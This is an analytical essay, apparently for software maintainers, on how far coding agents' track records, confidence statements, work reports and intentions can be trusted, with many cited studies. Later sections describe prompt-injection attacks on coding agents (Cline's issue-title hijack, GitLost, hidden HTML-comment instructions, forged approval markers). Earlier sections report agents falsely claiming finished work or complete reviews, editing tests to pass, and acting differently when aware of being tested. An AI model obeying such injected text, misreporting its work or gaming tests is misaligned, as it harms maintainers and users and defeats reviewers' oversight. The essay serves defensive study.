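A developer is consistent when whatever produces her work, such as her knowledge of the code and her habit of running the tests, stays stable from one task to the next. Reputation is the record of her past work, so a newcomer can be consistent without having a reputation.

Someone who can fix a hard bug can usually fix a similar, easier one, so a developer's past work is often a good guide to her next change. With a coding agent, this inference can fail in four ways:

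- The agent fixes the leap-year bug on one run and gets it wrong on the next, with the same instructions.
- It is reliable on leap years but makes mistakes with time zones.
- Its developer or operator changes the model or its settings and keeps the same name.
- Several accounts run the same model and all make the same mistake.

### Two agents that pass 90% of tasks

Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing any task on each run. It will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Suppose an uneven agent always passes 90 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten, which all involve time zones. Both agents average 90%, but running each task five times would tell them apart, because the uneven agent would either pass all five runs of a task or fail all five.

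A list of merged changes would not distinguish the uneven agent from the erratic one nearly as well. On five different tasks chosen at random, the uneven agent passes all five about 58% of the time, almost the same rate as the erratic one. To tell them apart, someone would have to repeat a task or notice what the failures have in common.

The difference matters when a reviewer has time to read only ten of 100 changes closely. A reviewer who knows about the uneven agent's time-zone problem can read the ten time-zone changes and catch every failure, whereas any ten changes from the erratic agent contain one failure on average. A second attempt helps with the erratic agent, since both attempts fail only 1% of the time, although a person or a test still has to work out which one succeeded. It doesn't help with the uneven agent, so the maintainer would do better to give time-zone work to someone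 else.

### How much coding agents vary between runs

Real agents fall somewhere between these two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that check the fixes. From their results, one can estimate how often two of these agents would pass a task over five runs:

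| | Passes all five | Passes some | Fails all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent (hypothetical, 90% average) | 59% | 41% | Almost 0% |
| Uneven agent (hypothetical, 90% average) | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Devstral-2 (63.5% average) | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| DeepSWE (34.4% average) | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |

If Devstral-2 had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 10% of them five times in a row. The actual figure was 49.1%, so it was closer to the uneven agent than to the erratic one. Many of its failures recurred on the same tasks, which a maintainer might learn to recognise. But on more than a quarter of the tasks, it passed in some runs and failed in others.

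A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Turning it down to zero did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small differences then led to different approaches.

Newer measurements also show large gaps between passing a task once and passing it every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when the agents had to pass all three attempts at a task instead of at least one. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code on problems from operations research, such as scheduling. Of 34 hard tasks, it passed 11 in at least one of three runs but only 1 in all three. Of 32 easy tasks, it passed 18 at least once and 7 all three times. These benchmarks deliberately include difficult work, so results on routine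 fixes probably vary less.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general research tasks. It scored outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass a given task, and averaged this over all tasks. The erratic agent would score 0.64 and the uneven agent 1. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The tasks did not include code review or bug fixing, so the results may not apply exactly to that work.

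An agent that always fails would also score 1, so consistency is useful only alongside a measure of quality. For example, *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested how well agents could improve code without changing what it does, and one agent built on GPT-4.1 had an overall improvement score of exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

A consistent way of working also doesn't guarantee consistent code. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents across 200 combinations of model and task. Variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to how similar the final patches were. A reviewer who watches an agent follow a familiar routine therefore learns little about whether it would write the same fix again.

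### Skill on one task as evidence about another

Reviewers can't test every kind of task, so they generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

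People did not change their beliefs for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so they did not treat every success as evidence of general ability. But some of their inferences were wrong. In one case, people who saw Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

The researchers trained a small language model to predict people's revised beliefs and compared its predictions with how eight models actually performed. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst for one who required 99%, apparently because its successes made people too confident. The evidence for this reversal is weak, although it is often cited as a warning that more capable models can be more misleading. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models scored 0.392 and 0.379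 on a scale from 0 to 1. The beliefs were also simulated, each based on a single observed answer.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that one reason for such errors is that people expect AI to struggle with what humans find hard. The study used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's results.

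Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 choices between an AI and a human, learning after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was better on problems that people found hard, and humans on the easy ones. At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both kinds of problem when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A coding agent that writes friendly comments under a human-sounding name might likewise encourage reviewers to judge it as they would a colleague.

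Studies of newer models disagree about how well a task's difficulty for people predicts AI performance. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models that could reason at length still failed some trivial versions of famous puzzles. But *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found considerable overlap between the problems that people and models found hard, using 160 problems that required inferring a likely explanation. People averaged 84.6% on the problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on those that at least three-quarters got wrong. So the mismatch that Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT 3.5 doesn't hold for every model and task.

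More recent experiments on people's beliefs suggest that they still generalise from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI whose accuracy differed across grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3–4 points higher. Within each task, they revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. A reviewer who behaved this way would carry over some trust from an agent's date fixes to its password handling, then adjust that trust too slowly.

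People may also give an AI's record less weight than a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people the same sequences of successful and failed predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A high success rate changed participants' beliefs most when they thought the human had made the predictions. People can discount an AI's successes and still apply them to the wrong task, so this result is compatible with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found.

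*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer broad competence from success on a narrow task. With people, the inference is often reasonable because many human skills depend on general abilities. Whether it is reasonable with an agent depends on how the agent's skills are related, which a reviewer can't learn from one impressive fix.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a problem caused by too much caution. Users who delegate only tasks they already consider safe never see results from other tasks, so they don't find out when a new model becomes good at them. A maintainer who banned agents from database code two years ago may be relying on an outdated belief.

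### A different system under the same name

An agent's disposition depends on its model, its instructions and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Any of these can change while the product and account names stay the same. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. DeepSWE passed 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Reviewers could easily miss similar changes when a pull request names only the product.

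Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that model providers' updates can make results drift over time, and that repeating a test locally can't remove this drift. Human developers change too, but switching text editors rarely halves a developer's success rate overnight.

A maintainer would find it hard to spot such a change from a few pull requests. If an update cut an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, the expected number of failures in the next 20 pull requests would rise from two to four. But an unchanged agent would have four or more failures about 13% of the time, so four failures would be weak evidence that the agent had changed. An update can also improve an agent, and then its old record makes it look worse than it is.

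### The same mistake from many accounts

If two developers independently propose the same leap-year fix, their agreement is some evidence that the fix is right. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if the two submissions come from accounts running the same agent, and its reliability varies from task to task, both could be wrong 10% of the time, and the second submission would add no evidence.

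Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to choose the same wrong answers, especially if they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

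Combining many models may therefore help less than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on the answers to legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. None of these three studies tested code, where there are more ways to be wrong than on a multiple-choice test. But they give some reason to doubt that a second model reviewing an agent's work will catch everything the agent missed.

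Shared errors have one advantage for maintainers. If one account's agent treats 1900 as a leap year, agents on other accounts that run the same model may well do so too, and a maintainer can search all of those agents' changes for the mistake. A person's misunderstanding is less likely to recur across unrelated contributors. But to do this search, the maintainer has to know which model wrote each change, and many pull requests don't include this information.

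### Testing one version thousands of times

So far, agents look less consistent than people, but their consistency is much easier to test. Anyone with access to a fixed version of an agent can give it the same task repeatedly, without it remembering earlier attempts. A person who fixed the leap-year bug yesterday would remember the answer, and nobody would agree to 1,000 attempts.

This can make an agent's success rate much easier to measure. If 18 of a developer's last 20 changes were good, a 95% confidence interval for her underlying success rate runs from roughly 70% to 97%. If a fixed agent passes 900 of 1,000 independent tests, the interval is roughly 88% to 92%. The tester can also compare results by type of task and find the time-zone problem before a user does.

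Measurement may even help predict performance on new kinds of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates tasks on 18 scales, such as how much attention or reasoning they demand, and profiles the level a model can handle on each scale. The method uses this profile to predict whether the model will succeed on a task it hasn't tried. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). If such predictions are also accurate for long coding tasks, uneven skill would be a much smaller problem, because reviewers would know which work to check most closely.

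Test results apply to a pull request only if the agent that wrote it matches the one that was tested. The tester therefore has to keep the model version, scaffold, tools and settings fixed, and test again when any of them changes. Jarmak recommends recording with the results when the provider doesn't offer a fixed version. The tests should also vary the wording of instructions, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to harmless rephrasing.

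Even simple comparisons need repeated runs. Jarmak describes a test on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 points. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, because most of the original difference had come from one unusually low score.

The tasks also need to resemble the work the agent will do. A thousand runs on web-page fixes give a precise estimate for web-page fixes but are little help in predicting how the agent will do on date arithmetic. A project could build a better test from its own past bugs, as long as the agent can't look up the original fixes.

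Finally, the tests have to measure whether the work is good. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 recorded passes on a benchmark of professional tasks. They checked whether the grading was sound, whether the agent had really done the work, whether it had reported the outcome truthfully and whether the result was stable. Only 22.6% of the passes cleared all four checks. Some of the others may have been valid, since a pass also failed if the researchers couldn't rerun its grader. Still, a high score on a weak test would mostly show that the agent consistently passes that test.

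A company that runs its own agents can meet most of these requirements with effort. A volunteer maintainer who receives a stranger's pull request usually can't, because she doesn't know which version of the agent wrote it or what instructions it had. Even if the operator names a well-tested model, she has to trust that claim unless the project can verify how the change was produced.

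## Stated confidence and supporting evidence

The developer who submits the leap-year fix might write that she has tested every year from 1901 to 2099 but isn't sure about 1900. A sensible reviewer would start with 1900. Reviewers use hedges like this to decide where to look, explanations to learn what a change should do, and claims of testing to decide what they can skip.

Stated confidence saves reviewers time only if authors tend to be less sure of the parts of their work that are wrong. An author who is equally sure of everything gives the reviewer no help in choosing what to read. Authors must also be honest, and an agent risks less than a person does by falsely claiming to have run tests.

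### Measuring calibration

Measuring an author's calibration requires recording the author's confidence in each change and later finding out whether the change was right. The usual measure of calibration error groups changes by stated confidence. It takes the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its changes that were right, then averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all changes, where p is the stated probability that a change is right and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better on both measures.

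If an agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 changes and 60 are correct, its calibration error is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Each correct change adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each faulty one adds 0.81, so the Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100 = 0.33. A reviewer who checks only changes with a stated confidence below 80% would miss all 40 faulty changes.

The table compares this agent with two others that also get 60 of 100 changes right, assuming that a check catches every fault:

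| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Changes checked | Faulty changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 | 40 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% on 50 changes (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 50 | 5 |

An agent that states 60% every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reviewer still has to check every change. Only the agent that varies its confidence lets the reviewer safely skip much of that work. AUROC measures how well an agent's stated confidence separates right changes from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right change received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The two agents that always state the same number score 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the agent that varies its confidence scores 0.81.

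### Agents forecasting their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some did so before the work began, and others after reading the finished patch. A third group was told to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

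| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score after reading the patch | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

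Forecasting each model's actual success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, much better than the agents' own. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are also too close to 0.5 to show that the agents could tell good patches from bad ones.

Reading the patch didn't seem to improve forecasts. For all three models, forecasts made before any code existed had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after reading the patch, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the agent reading it more confident. On one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the early forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After reading the patch, an agent built on the same model put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

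The researchers also asked for confidence estimates during the work. Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so growing doubt wasn't a useful warning of failure.

The forecasting agents could read code but not run it, so they lacked evidence that a working agent normally has. The models also date from around the end of 2025.

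### What a report of finished work is worth

Agents rarely state their confidence in a pull request as a percentage and usually just report that the work is done. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer models on 69 long projects, each made up of 5 to 15 steps that would take an agent up to several hours. The agents failed 65% of the steps. When an agent reported a step as complete and named no shortcoming, it had still failed the step 57% of the time.

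Agents gave such unqualified reports for 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, compared with 4 for the hard-to-fake description in the earlier hypothetical. The same figures imply that agents failed about 77% of the steps for which they didn't give an unqualified report. A reviewer therefore has some reason to check more carefully when a report admits a gap, but little reason to check less carefully when a report is unqualified.

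When a model reported a step without qualification, the step had in fact failed 26% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. For most steps, a single failed check meant failure, so many of the failed steps probably contained mostly working code.

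Lack of time explains few of the failures, because only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a better explanation, based on tests with business software. It points out that agents get an error message when code crashes but often no feedback when it runs and does the wrong thing. They may therefore treat code that runs as a finished task.

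False reports are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the record of what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. Most reports make several claims, so the share of unfaithful claims is lower.

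Many false claims accompany real work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The tests couldn't show where the code had gone.

Agents also overstate how much they have read, which matters when a project uses them as reviewers. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit within each model's context window. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents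 that had opened every file.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A reviewer can compare a pull request's description with its code without seeing the agent's session. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this automatically for 23,247 agent pull requests and flagged 1.7% as seriously inconsistent. In a smaller set they classified by hand, the most common problem (45%) was a description of changes the agent never made.

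The 1.7% is much lower than Yang and colleagues' 37%, mainly because the two studies looked for different things. Gong and colleagues' software checked rough signs, such as whether a description that mentioned tests came with changes to test files. A false claim that a fix handles 1900 would probably pass. The software also missed almost half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample.

Projects accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the rest. Unfinished work probably explains much of the gap, though reviewers may also notice mismatches and penalize them. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from GitHub's Copilot, and projects accepted only 3% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some flagged descriptions were plans the agent never carried out. For Cursor, Devin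 and Claude Code, the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant, although few of their pull requests were flagged.

### Claims, self-written tests and independent checks

A reviewer may treat three different things as evidence that the leap-year fix works: the agent's claim that the fix handles 1900, a passing test that the agent wrote, and an independent check, such as comparing the new code's output with that of an established calendar library for every date from 1600 to 2400.

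A reviewer can use a claim to decide what to check. A self-written test shows that the code does what its author expected, which helps catch slips and later changes that break something. If the author misunderstood the task, the test can't reveal it, but an independent check can because its expected answers don't come from the author.

Zeng and colleagues saw this difference in their agents' sessions. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, even though the published standard in its workspace gave the correct order. When some agents passed a step that others failed, those that passed had mostly checked their work against something other than their own reading of the task. Opus 5.5, for example, built an established test suite for an encryption protocol and fixed the bugs it exposed.

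An agent can run an independent check itself, but the reviewer still needs to be able to rerun it, since a report that the check passed is only another claim. Jarmak similarly treats an agent's own report as a sign that work is ready for checking, not that it is complete. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions passed an external check.

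Existing tests are a good independent check only if the agent doesn't tamper with them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways in which agents pass tests without solving the task. They may change the expected output, skip a test or write code that handles only the examples in the visible tests. ImpossibleBench measures this behavior with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. According to *Truthgate* (2026), leading models often passed them anyway, by modifying the tests or by other means. Agents probably do this less often in routine work, where an honest solution usually exists.

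These results give some support to reviewers who say they rely less on passing tests when an AI wrote the code. Two checks are more useful than distrusting all tests, though. Running the project's old tests on the new code shows whether the agent had to change them to get a pass. A few such changes will be legitimate, because the project wanted different behaviour. Running the new tests on the old code shows whether they detect the bug. Many of the tests accompanying the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues reran would have failed this second check.

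### How current models compare with those of 2025

Recent system cards, in which AI companies describe a model's safety tests, report that models have become more honest about their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed tasks. An earlier improvement was larger, with a rate of dishonest summaries of coding work of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 card.

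Improvement on one test may not carry over to another. When Smyth and colleagues tested Fable 5, it left files unopened in 53 of 100 reviews, and its reports on 40 of those 53 were misleading. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to make low-harm claims it knew were false, which could matter if an operator tells an agent to make its work sound better tested than it is.

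OpenAI reports that, in a simulation using over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its model Sol. These flags cover other misaligned behaviour as well as false reports. Transformer reports that Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said he did not find such sudden drops encouraging. A developer can sometimes train away the behaviour that a test measures while leaving similar behaviour in place.

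Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's investigators linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the results, or in which direction.

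The newest models are probably more candid than those of 2025, but no study here gives both generations the same forecasting test. Early stopping still happens, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when "a turn ends before the work is done".

### People are overconfident too

Psychologists have long found that people underestimate how long their own projects will take and are often too sure of their answers, especially to hard questions. Kaddour and colleagues used tasks that the models mostly failed, and human developers might well have been overconfident about them too. The researchers didn't ask any developers, so the experiment can't show whether agents are more overconfident than people.

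The available comparison, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), found that agents described individual commits better than people did, but people were better at summarising a whole pull request. People's tests, like agents' tests, can repeat their author's misunderstanding, so it would be unfair to demand independent checks only from agents.

The better reason for treating people differently from agents is that reviewers can learn what a colleague's words mean. A maintainer may know that one contributor writes "should be fine" only after careful testing, while another writes it without testing at all. That knowledge usually stays useful for years. With an agent, it may stop being useful when the model changes, and a reviewer can't tell whether the operator deleted the agent's hedges before submitting the work.

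### Correcting confidence with outcome data

A reviewer with enough of an agent's past results can correct for its overconfidence. If changes stated at 90% turn out right 60% of the time, the reviewer can read "90%" as 60%. Platt scaling does this by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate seen in past results. Kaddour and colleagues found that it cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The 0.01 may be too low, since they don't report testing the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it.

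Platt scaling doesn't normally change which patches the agent is most confident about, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. In the worked example, it would turn the agent that always states 90% into the one that always states 60%. The reviewer would then know that every change needs checking, but not which to check first.

Separating successes from failures more reliably requires better information. When agents were told to look for bugs, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but it did not rise for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the gains could be due to chance. Other methods predict success without asking the agent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses past results and task features to estimate an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, then uses both estimates to predict success on new tasks. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a separate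 model to estimate whether code will run without errors, which is easier to establish than whether the code is correct.

Software can also check reports against the session record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A company that keeps its agents' session records could use such a detector, but an outside maintainer usually sees only the pull request.

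If open-source projects review confident submissions less closely, an operator could also exploit this by telling an agent to state 95% confidence every time. A correction based on honestly reported confidence would then mislead the reviewer.

### Whether explanations help or only persuade

An explanation can make a reviewer more accurate or just more willing to agree. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants real pull requests, each with an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject it. Some recommendations came with no explanation, some with review comments, and some with both comments and notes on the relevant lines of code.

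Participants trusted the AI most when they had the full explanation, rating it 3.99 out of 5 on average, but they agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when they had only the comments. Trust and agreement were both lowest without any explanation. The researchers suggest that the extra detail may have led people to question the recommendations more. More questioning would be a good sign, but the agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, because participants can agree with a wrong recommendation. The explanations came from an AI reviewer, and people may respond differently to an AI defending code it wrote.

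An explanation probably helps more when the reviewer can check it. For example, "The old code divides by 4 but ignores the exception for century years" refers to a line and a rule that a reviewer can confirm in a minute, while "The logic now handles all edge cases" contains nothing specific to check.

A specific explanation can still be wrong. About 12% of the admitted false claims that Yang and colleagues classified were faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent blamed a single audio component for an app's silence, although none of its observations pointed to that component in particular. A reviewer who accepted the diagnosis might have examined that component and missed the real cause elsewhere.

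## Intent and hijacked instructions

Reviewers look for different problems in a change depending partly on what they believe about the author's motives. A maintainer who thinks a developer means the project well checks her leap-year fix for mistakes, such as a wrong answer for 1900, while one who suspects her also looks for sabotage, such as a new download in the installation script or an odd file among the test data. When reviewers rely on intent, they rely on their belief that the author wants the project to do well. That belief allows lighter checking mainly because they can skip the search for sabotage.

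Inferring good intent from useful work is usually safe with people. Few people would fix a library's date handling in order to harm the library, and keeping up the pretence takes sustained effort. The xz attacker did useful work for more than two years before planting the backdoor. A person who starts a task honestly also tends to finish it honestly. Of these assumptions, this last one fails most easily with an agent.

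### Three purposes behind one change

When a developer writes the leap-year fix by hand, her purpose is the only one that normally matters. When a coding agent writes it, three purposes can shape the result:

- **The operator's purpose** is what the person running the agent wants, such as correct dates.
- **The model's purpose** is the goal that the agent's actions actually serve, which may differ from what the operator wanted.
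- **The outside writer's purpose** is what someone else hoped to achieve by writing text that the agent reads along the way, such as a bug report or a comment in the code.

Within one task, a human colleague's purpose rarely differs from the one she was given. She may misunderstand the bug, but if the bug's reporter asked her to send the project's passwords to a stranger, she would know that the reporter had no right to ask. An agent's purpose can diverge from its assigned one within minutes, without the operator noticing. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, some reviewers complained that the intent of AI-authored changes was unclear.

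### Why an agent can act for a stranger

Most software keeps instructions apart from data. If someone names a calendar event "delete all other events", the calendar displays the name and deletes nothing. But a language model receives its developer's rules, the operator's request and the bug report as one stream of text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, explain that it has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. It has to judge from context which sentences to follow. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means writing text that leads the model to follow the wrong ones.

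An agent that follows a stranger's instructions acts with whatever access its operator gave it, so the stranger doesn't need the operator's password. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one party and uses it on behalf of another. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text on Microsoft's development platform that could make a coding agent retrieve sensitive data using the permissions of the developer who ran it.

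On GitHub, anyone can hide such text in an HTML comment, which the site doesn't display but most agents receive. A maintainer and an agent can therefore see different text in the same bug report. This can also happen without an attack. Nakibly and Babo found a pull request to pandas-stubs, a companion to the data library pandas, with a full plan for an AI agent in text marked "invisible to human reviewers". The plan was harmless, but a reviewer who read only the page would not have known what the agent had been asked to do.

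### Incidents in software projects

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. According to The Hacker News (2026), its maintainers set up an automated workflow to save work, in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. The workflow gave the agent far more access than this job needed. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that anyone with a GitHub account could use an issue's title to take control of the agent and then reach the credentials Cline used to publish releases.

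On 17 February 2026, an unknown party used a stolen publishing credential to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that installed the AI agent OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. It was available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the update didn't start its background service. Khan did not carry out the attack, and in a statement listed by the AI Incident Database he says he tested the weakness only on a copy of the Cline project.

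Cline's maintainers meant well throughout. Users who trusted them were right about their intentions but still installed something the maintainers had never chosen to ship.

In a second case, the researcher Levi demonstrated in *GitLost* that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's own agent to reveal material from the organisation's private repositories. The agent had insider access but was reading text that anyone could write.

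Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text addressed to AI agents in 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They confirmed 2,281 cases. Only 43 of these, or about one per 3.3 million items searched, were attacks on someone else's agent. Most of the others came from projects coordinating or configuring their own agents.

The attacks were rare but deliberate. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted new issues, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied the project's setup. Nineteen tried to steal credentials, 16 tried to divert the agent to some other job, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for example by claiming that someone had already approved the issue. Checking account age would have been a poor defence. Among the 35 attacks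 whose author's account still existed, the median account age at the time of posting was 2.8 years.

One attempt directly targeted a code change. The owner of a small Discord game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player asked for a new command that would also award that player a million points, and told the agent to keep the award secret during review. An agent that followed the request would have produced a pull request from an honest operator that contained both a feature the operator was happy to add and a stranger's hidden cheat.

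The true number of attacks is higher, because the census counted only hidden text. It would have missed an attack using the weakness Khan found at Cline, which involved an issue's visible title. The census also covers few comments.

Projects may also be creating new openings for attackers. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers in ten projects that record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check for the project's own agents. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. Whether an agent would accept a forged marker depends on whether it checks who posted it, and the researchers did not test this. They saw no attacker copy a real marker.

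### How often injections succeed

Anthropic tests its models against an attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's summary of the June 2026 system card. The improvement may be narrower than these figures suggest, since Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of injection attacks.

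An independent test found much higher rates. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in files inside a code repository and then gave agents routine jobs there. In one job, preparing the software environment, the instructions were in a configuration file. In another, running the tests, they were in a test file. These are the results for the standard wording of each request:

| Agent and model | Preparing the environment: attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Running the tests: attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
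|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
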